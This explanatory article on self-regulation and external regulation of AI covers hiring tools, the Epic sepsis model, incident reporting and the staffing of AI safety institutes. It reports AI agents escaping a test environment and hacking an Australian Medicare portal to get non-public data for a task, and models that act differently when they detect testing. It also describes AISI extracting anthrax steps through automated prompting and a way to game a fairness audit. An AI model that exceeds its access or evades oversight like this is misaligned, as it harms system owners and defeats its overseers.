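# Self-regulation and external regulation of AI: expertise, testing standards and results

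## What are self-regulation and external regulation of AI?

Self-regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the companies that build or use AI systems write, monitor and enforce their own safety rules. External regulation means rules set by law, which a public body or a court can enforce. Much of what happens in practice is co-regulation, which falls between the two. The law sets a duty, and companies or private bodies write the detailed rules or check compliance. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, defines regulation broadly as the use of rules, incentives and penalties to change behaviour, which covers all three.

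### A hiring tool and the organisations around it

Suppose a supermarket chain receives thousands of job applications a month and buys software that reads each CV and scores the applicant. The software company pays another company for access to a large language model (a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to read and write) instead of training its own. It then adds its own instructions, a scoring scale and a screen where recruiters see the ranking.

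Both of those companies are developers, meaning organisations that build an AI model or system. EU law calls them providers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the law sets different duties for the provider of a general-purpose model and the provider of a system built on top of it. The supermarket chain is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules. For this tool, it could be the agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, or a data protection authority.

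Standards bodies and evaluators also have a good deal of influence, though no legal power. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bring experts together to agree on documents that set out how to build, manage or test a product. Evaluators run the tests. An evaluator might give the hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name, and compare the scores. The work is an audit if the evaluator checks the tool against stated criteria and had no part in building or running it.

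### Four jobs, and who does them

A rule against unfair hiring software works only if people do four jobs. First, someone has to write the rule, for instance that the tool must not score women below equally qualified men. Second, someone has to check whether companies follow it, which takes records of applicants and scores. Third, someone has to judge the evidence, because if women's scores are four points lower on average, the gap could reflect a breach, chance or a real difference in experience. Fourth, someone has to punish breaches with a fine, a cancelled contract or the loss of a certificate.

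This list adapts one in *Markets, Self-Regulation, and Government Enforcement in the Protection of Personal Information*, a 1997 paper by the legal scholar Peter Swire for a US government study of privacy. The paper divides regulation the way constitutions divide the state: legislation (defining the rules), enforcement (bringing cases) and adjudication (deciding them). An industry can take on any of these, so Swire thought it too blunt to argue for or against "self-regulation" as a whole. For example, industry groups write technical standards for construction, and local governments adopt them into building codes that builders must follow by law. State bar associations in the US go further, since they can both bring and decide cases against lawyers.

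None of Swire's three stages is specifically for monitoring what companies do, although the problem comes up throughout the rest of the paper. For example, a customer who wants to know which company sold her name could give each one a different middle initial and see which initial appears on junk mail, but Swire considered such tricks laborious and easy to defeat. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) lists monitoring, along with writing requirements and penalising violations, but leaves out judging. For AI, it helps to include both monitoring and judging, because a regulator could have every score the hiring tool produced and still be unable to tell whether the scores were unfair.

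In pure self-regulation, companies do all four jobs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, describes self-regulation in the AI industry as a system in which the participants set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. Its examples include the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and companies' scaling policies, an early form of frontier safety framework (a company's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models). A company can also hand the judging to a panel it creates, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board is legally independent, but Meta funds it, as Wong points out in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*.

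Regulation counts as co-regulation when the law gives a private body a formal role in it. *Regulatory structures*, the Professional Standards Councils' Australian guide to the regulation of professions, applies this test to professional associations. The table applies it to four kinds of rule that might govern the hiring tool.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who sees whether companies follow it | Who judges the evidence | Who punishes a breach | Type |
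|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's ethics code | The company | The company | The company, or a panel it sets up | The company; customers and staff can leave | Self-regulation |
| A pledge to a government | Companies, often in talks with officials | Mostly the companies | Nobody with formal authority | Nobody formally; officials and the press can apply pressure | Self-regulation |
| A certified standard | A standards body's committee | A certifier, whom the company pays | The certifier | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate | Self-regulation if voluntary; co-regulation if the law gives it effect |
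| A statute | The legislature, with detail from a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, then the courts | The regulator or the courts | External regulation, or co-regulation if private bodies do part of the work |

The last two rows overlap. The same standard can be a private matter in one country and carry legal weight in another. In the EU, a developer who follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the law. Statutes also often leave much of the work to companies. Hadfield and Clark describe the EU's AI Act as allowing most developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many hiring tools, to certify their own compliance. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, though Gardhouse and colleagues note that a company that follows it also gains a presumption of conformity.

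Hadfield and Clark classify nearly all Western AI rules, mandatory or voluntary, as management-based regulation, in which each firm assesses its own risks and draws up its own plan for managing them. On that view, a statute differs from a company code mainly in whether anyone outside the firm can overrule its assessment or plan, since the firm does most of the daily work under both.

### The technical deficit and the democratic deficit

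Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, see problems with either government or industry writing the rules for AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into legal requirements, while heavy reliance on self-regulation leaves the producers and users of AI unaccountable to democratic demands. The paper's 2026 version calls these problems the technical deficit and the democratic deficit.

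They define the technical deficit as a lack of technical detail about how developers' and deployers' systems must perform. Such detail exists for other products. Canada's toy rules, for example, set a flammability limit that a laboratory can test. A doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Makers of aircraft software in the US can show that they meet the safety rules by following the methods and tests in DO-178C, a detailed industry standard.

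No comparable text defines "fair" for a hiring tool, and part of the difficulty is mathematical. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the experience the job needs, a perfectly accurate tool would invite those 80 people, which is half of the men but under a third of the women. A tool that invited 40 from each group would make the rates equal, but it would have to reject ten qualified men and invite ten women without the experience. Each tool is fair by one common measure and unfair by another, and no tool can satisfy all the measures at once.

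Governments have mostly hoped that standards bodies would supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark call this "a false hope". Their main example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts against those objectives and keep records. The business chooses the objectives and every technical detail, so the maker of the hiring tool could pick either measure of fairness and still meet the standard.

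Even a more detailed standard would have what they call a democratic deficit, because it would hand political trade-offs to private actors who do not answer to the public. When engineers settled the dimensions of screw threads and the safety of steam boilers on riverboats, few people objected, because everyone wanted safe boilers. Whether an employer should equalise invitation rates or treat equally qualified people alike is a political choice, which societies normally leave to legislators, specialised regulators, judges and juries. The AI Act's definition of "risk", given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The two deficits match these two parts fairly well, since estimating a probability takes technical skill, while deciding how much a harm matters is largely a question of values.

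Neither deficit is as fixed as this suggests. Hadfield and Clark describe how a committee of China's standards administration turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. So a state can get precise rules written, but precise rules are not necessarily good ones. Hadfield and Clark say that the effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown.

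A rule written into statute may also fail to serve the public. Swire warned that an industry may persuade a government to enact the rules the industry would have written for itself, or rules that protect it even better. His example was a 1969 US law on tobacco warnings, which let companies that complied with it block many lawsuits. Wong sees a similar danger in "soft law", meaning principles and codes that no government can directly enforce. Legislators who lack technical skill may copy soft law into statute along with the companies' priorities. Their lack of skill then produces a democratic deficit within government itself. The wider problem, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is usually called regulatory capture.

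Hadfield and Clark also promote a remedy, regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. Clark works for a company that such rules would cover. Their diagnosis does not depend on regulatory markets being a good remedy.

### Information and expertise

A regulator that "lacks technical knowledge" may lack information, because the hiring tool's scores and design documents are on company servers, or it may have all of these and lack the expertise to understand them. Economists call the first situation information asymmetry. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) illustrates it with a job candidate who knows more about their own abilities than the employer does. The paper treats differences in skill as a separate matter.

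Lawsuits show how self-regulation and external regulation combine. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) study disputes over AI and older automated systems, and point to pending cases such as *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns hiring software. They identify seven things that companies have and their challengers usually lack. Four are information: the model, the data, the documentation and the logs of how the system behaved in use. The other three are the means of using that information: expertise, computing power and infrastructure such as testing software. They find that debates about access tend to neglect these three.

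One example is FST, a program that analyses DNA evidence. A US court ordered the release of its source code, and an audit then found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. Neither the documentation nor the published method had revealed this choice, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The discovery depended on both the court order and people able to read the code.

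A regulator that lacks information needs legal powers to require disclosure, carry out inspections and order companies to keep records. These powers can be hard to start using. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that arises when a company uses an AI system only in-house. The regulator cannot demand facts about the system's capabilities and uses until it has shown that the law covers the system, but it needs those facts to show this. One solution is a law that requires companies to identify themselves.

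A regulator that lacks expertise needs skilled staff, which it cannot get by ordering companies to disclose information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports a severe shortage of US federal staff with AI skills and attributes it to uncompetitive pay. Regulators can draw on the companies' expertise, but according to the same paper, it comes mixed with self-interest.

The remedies can partly substitute for each other. Cen and colleagues argue that a party without full access to a model may be able to compensate with fuller documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests. Expertise seems the hardest to replace, because someone has to design the tests and interpret the results.

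How much disclosure helps may also depend on the system. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts the most capable AI models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts only slightly better than untrained volunteers, and only trade secrecy hides its workings, so a duty to disclose would remove most of the obstacle. Some recent models behave differently when they detect a test, and even full access to their inner workings and training records does not establish how they will behave outside it. Rost rated only six cases, without other raters, and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. It is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which notes that even developers find it difficult to interpret how their models reach decisions. If the maker of the language model cannot explain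 why the hiring tool ranked one applicant above another, the regulator cannot get the answer by demanding disclosure or hiring an expert, and research is needed to find it.

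## Why do developers, deployers and regulators see different risks in the same system?

Developers, deployers and regulators can all be competent and honest and still disagree about how dangerous an AI system is. They disagree mainly because they observe different facts, encounter the system in different settings, stand to gain or lose different things, and belong to professions that use "risk" to mean different things.

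### What each party can observe

The company that built the language model behind the hiring tool has the training data, the results of its own tests and the versions of the model that only its staff use. The supermarket chain has none of this, but its recruiters know things that the developer does not. For example, they may know that they open only the ten highest-ranked CVs, or that warehouse applicants write their CVs on phones and lose points for layout. A regulator sees neither the training data nor the recruiters at work, but it receives complaints about many employers. One rejected applicant's complaint proves little, but forty complaints about eight chains using the same tool could show a pattern that no chain would find in its own records.

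For testing, the developer's knowledge matters most. Evaluations need data, logs and access to the model, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), and these are mainly in the hands of the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies therefore largely decide what gets tested, who tests it and which results become public. Organisations that adopt AI need tests in their own setting but rarely get the developer's information to run them. (Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more outside testing.)

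A regulator's view across firms depends on the reports it receives. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment during an in-house test of their hacking skills and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI discussed another episode, the "wiki incident", only after Reuters wrote about it. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by AI.

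### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as searching websites and running code) broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from a national health statistics body. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

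OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

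The government therefore did not know about the breach for 83 days. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had the evidence in its records but had not documented the breach. For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but the government did not. A legal reporting deadline could have shortened the second period, but only closer monitoring by OpenAI of its own agents could have shortened the first, because a company cannot report something it has not noticed. The government was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email.

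The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the episode. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had been constructive after its first email, but that the timing and method of disclosure were "inadequate". The reviewers accepted that developers can best see how their models behave, but added that even developers do not know the full extent of the risks. They recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has since announced plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

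OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence in its review that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The prime minister also described the direct effects as minor. The breach matters here mainly because, for almost three months, OpenAI knew more about it than the website's owner did.

### Systems that never leave the company

In-house systems like that agent are the hardest for a regulator to see. Users complain about public chatbots, researchers test them and journalists write about them, but none of this happens with a model that only a company's own staff use. In-house systems may also be riskier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which developers often use for research. Staff can also give in-house systems powers that no customer would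 get, such as permission to change the company's code or start training a new model.

A regulator normally first establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information, judges whether the company complies and punishes any breach. With in-house AI, the regulator cannot complete the first step, because it needs facts, such as the computing power used in training, that it cannot demand until it has shown that the law applies.

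The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) on request. But officials cannot send a request to a company they do not know about, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a system leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful system in-house for years, in breach of the bill's requirement to take part, and nobody outside would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released it.

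New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. Officials therefore know which companies to ask, but not which systems each company runs or how capable they are. California's SB 53 has no register. Both states require quarterly summaries of the risks from in-house use, but not the test data behind them, so officials can't independently check the summaries. Systems can also change between reports. A model that the company assessed in January may be retrained daily and given new tools throughout February, and the company decides whether the changes are big enough to disclose before the next report.

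Other countries have less. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements, including no legal powers to access models, no controls on internal deployment and no mandatory incident reporting.

Companies have reasonable objections to giving regulators broader powers. Their models and test methods are valuable trade secrets, which could leak from a regulator's files. A rule that treated every experiment as a "deployment" would also burden ordinary research. Kwon and Casper take both objections seriously but note that other industries have dealt with similar ones. US nuclear plants, for instance, have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data.

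### The setting in which each party meets the system

A developer usually tests a system on the data it has, while a deployer sees how the system works with its own users. One example is a model that Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

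Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on data from three sites. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

In 2021 the physician Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. When they compared a patient who had sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score about 63% of the time, while Epic's figures implied 76% to 83%. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis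 Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

Tests elsewhere mostly supported the Michigan team. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pools three studies covering 922,754 cases and reports a figure of 0.65. However, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests, so the model did worse than chance in one setting and matched Epic's best figure in another. Epic's results for its three sites and Michigan's for its own hospital could therefore both be right.

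In 2022, Epic released a second version of that model, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients, and reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It beat the old version at all four, and this time the developer's figure was about right. The table gives the results with the alert set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases counted.

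| Health system | Accuracy (area under the curve) | Score, out of 100, that triggers the alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Even with a good model, a hospital needs local numbers. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. At every site, at least 74% of alerts were for patients who did not develop sepsis. The last column shows the sepsis cases missing from the headline accuracy figure. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet back, so the calculation left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. The Michigan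 hospital still had to treat these patients, who made up almost a third of all its sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients, and say that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so. The best national figures come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run these checks, so the hospitals least able to cope with a bad tool may also be the least likely to detect it. Hospitals can also be slow to replace a weak tool. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model.

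The setting matters even more for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot foresee every use. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails. It may need an independent check only for the screening, and a good result in one setting should not automatically count in another.

### What each party gains or loses

A developer's income depends on releasing capable systems quickly. Kwon and Casper argue that in-house use adds to the pressure to move quickly, because the first company to automate its own research gains a compounding advantage, even if it skips some security to get there. A hospital that uses an AI system to alert staff faces different risks. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time, and a missed case may lead to a patient's death, so the hospital may care much more than the developer about how often the alert sounds.

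Regulators and governments have interests of their own, including how they look to voters. According to Information Age, the Medicare documents show that Australian government staffers worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

Different interests matter more because the parties cannot all see the same facts. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) analyse a regulator who sees only a system's outputs on a limited sample, while the company knows how the system works. A limited sample makes the regulator's job difficult because chance alone can produce a gap between groups. Suppose the hiring tool treats men and women identically and invites 40% of each. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, the two rates would still differ by five percentage points or more about half the time. With 1,000 of each, that would happen about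 one time in 40.

A larger sample does not stop a company from gaming the rule. Suppose the law forbids a gap of more than five points, and a company has two illegal tools, one that favours men by 20 points and one that favours women by 20. If the company sends each applicant to one tool or the other at random, the average gap disappears and the company passes, although it has improved neither tool. The regulator could forbid such mixtures, but in the output data a mixture looks the same as a tool with no bias, so the ban would also catch an honest company.

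Singh and colleagues prove a general version of this. A regulator who sees only outputs can deter every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one exactly when the failing results form a closed, convex set, so that any mixture of failing results also fails. Checklists tend to violate this condition because a company may be able to pass two items by mixing a model that fails one with a model that fails the other. The proof assumes that companies act rationally on what they expect to earn and that the regulator never sees inside the system. In the hiring example, inspecting the company's code would immediately expose the trick.

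### What each profession means by "risk"

Part of the dispute over the first sepsis model was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for. The Michigan team considered those codes too imprecise and wanted to know when patients became ill.

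The two sides could also disagree about what counts as a successful prediction. Epic's first model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order may be statistically correct but tell the doctor nothing new. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version, they therefore also measured its accuracy using only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or related tests. Accuracy fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct predictions were typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the site.

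The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether results are counted by patient or by individual score. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. In Michigan, its accuracy was 0.82 when counted by patient, but 0.75 when counted by individual score, with sepsis due within four hours. Across the four sites, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one such case. A developer can therefore truthfully quote 0.82 to a hospital whose nurses experience the lower accuracy of the individual scores.

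Something similar happened in Australia, where OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" in a website. The security staff at Services Australia handled it as one, confirming the flaw and starting to fix it. An AI safety specialist would have focused on the fact that an agent had hacked a government system to complete a routine research task. Fixing the website does not change that behaviour. PM&C found that officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so the government did not consider its wider implications early on.

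Laws also adopt a particular meaning of risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risk, which includes models that evade human oversight. Kalkar and colleagues criticise US proposals for independent verification because these have the same focus. A developer could truthfully report that its language model poses no catastrophic risk while a hiring tool built on it rejects qualified women.

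### What surveys show

Surveys can help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The main surveys cover the public, AI experts and people who use AI. They do not treat regulators or deployers as separate groups, so most of the evidence on those two groups comes from cases like the ones above.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Part of that gap may exist because the two groups expect different things to happen, and part may exist because they judge the same changes differently. But similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

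The public worries mostly about ordinary life. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 for its *Anthropic Public Record*. Job loss was the most common fear in every state. Overall, 64% of respondents feared it, and 56% feared cognitive dependency, or relying on AI to think for them. Respondents also had hopes for AI, and 48% named cures for diseases such as cancer among their top three.

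Such fears may not fade as people get used to AI, even if developers hope they will. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of people who already use its model Claude, users in jobs more exposed to AI worried more about losing them, and so did those who said that AI had sped up their work the most. An employer and an employee can agree that a tool halves the time a task takes, but the employer will count that as a saving while the employee sees a threat, and more information would not change either view.

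People in the same profession also disagree about values. Two hospitals with identical test results for the sepsis model could reasonably set the alert at different scores, because one is more worried about missed cases and the other about exhausted nurses. The public also has to weigh speed against safety. According to a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans want mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slow AI development.

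## How large is the expertise gap in government, and what narrows it?

The public bodies that check the most capable AI models are small. The EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute have perhaps 130 safety or technical specialists between them, and the US testing centre gets $10 million a year. The largest developers can pay a specialist at least five times what the European bodies offer. Of the three, only the AI Office can force a developer to hand over a model for testing, and it has had that power only since August 2026.

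### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In spring 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The parliamentary question followed news about Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from general release in April because it feared people would use the model to find and exploit security flaws.

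The EU AI Office has hired more slowly than planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. The following spring, the Commission still put the total at "more than 140".

On 31 July 2026, two days before its new enforcement powers took effect, the EU presented a new team to police AI companies. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, described the team as an additional 38 people, which is hard to reconcile with other counts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the powers at 36 people that same week. In late September, the New York Times still counted only about 40 people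 in the safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If 38 more people had joined that unit, it would have had nearly 80. Either they went to other units, they had not started, or the announcement mostly described existing staff.

There is no agreed figure for how many staff the EU AI Office needs. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. A report by the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

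### The US and UK testing bodies

The US equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another Associated Press story, published by ABC News, calls the centre "tiny" and puts its budget at $10 million a year. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

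CAISSI has lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). As of November, the head of CAISSI's parent institute was also its acting director.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House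 office.

Critics of this arrangement worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has changed its findings.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISSI's budget, according to the Associated Press. That implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

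The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at roughly 100, while AISI said in August 2025 that it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. The newspaper may have counted only the technical staff. AISI has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how their best models are trained.

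### Why governments struggle to hire

The most obvious reason for the gap is pay. The AI Office has advertised jobs with lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million.

Yet AISI has recruited people who gave up multimillion-dollar packages, so pay is not decisive for everyone. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

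AISI's success suggests that hiring rules matter too. The AI Office can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and the government freed it from much of the usual civil service procedure. Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced in August 2026 that it had appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

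The AI Office's work may also be less attractive than AISI's. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, many of them legal or administrative, while AISI's researchers can spend their time testing models.

In the US, security clearances and politics further shrink the pool of people the government can hire. Staff need clearances to run tests that use classified benchmarks, and these are generally open only to US citizens and can take months to obtain. President Trump repealed many of his predecessor's AI policies within hours of returning to office in 2025. Since 2024, what was then the US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Researchers who could work elsewhere may avoid an agency whose purpose can change after an election.

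### How dependence on industry leads to capture

A regulator that lacks AI expertise has to look for it outside government, and most of it is in the companies. This makes regulatory capture a particular danger for AI. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by Moritz von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes three ways it happens: through money and jobs, a shared outlook, and control of information.

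Money can influence a regulator without anything like a bribe. In the US, drug companies' fees pay for a significant part of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new drugs. Von Knebel links this dependence to faster approvals, but also to more drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

Something similar could develop in AI. In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory will not police either company, but a government that relies on them for such a large contribution has a reason to avoid quarrelling with them.

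A similar problem arises when people move from government to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official committee that reviews former ministers' jobs noted, in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, that he had made many decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. This isn't evidence that Sunak favoured Anthropic in office, and he has said publicly that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". But von Knebel argues that even the appearance of privileged access can make a regulator less legitimate and less able to get other companies to cooperate.

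Research on this "revolving door" has mixed results. Some studies find that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their last year in office. Others find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, presumably because those people know the rules best. If so, the hope of a later job could encourage officials to become experts.

Capture through a shared outlook is harder to detect, because the officials involved may be sincere. They may think of company researchers as colleagues, defer to famous ones, or feel loyal to people they have worked with for years. Both AISI and the AI Office have hired from the large AI companies. These recruits know where to look for problems, but they could bring their former employers' assumptions about which problems matter.

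Those assumptions do not always suit the companies. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. An official who shared that view would be unlikely to be lenient, but might pay little attention to unfair hiring software.

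A company can capture a regulator without money or friendship by controlling the information the regulator receives. It can send an overwhelming volume of technical documents, or only the results that suit it. A regulator with too few staff to run its own tests then has to base its decision on the company's evidence. Staff shortages therefore make every form of capture more likely.

### What state testing institutes have found

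AISI has the strongest public record of the three bodies. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one test, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax until AISI's staff used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The chatbot then gave a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. AISI keeps much of its research private, which makes it harder to judge how well the fixes hold.

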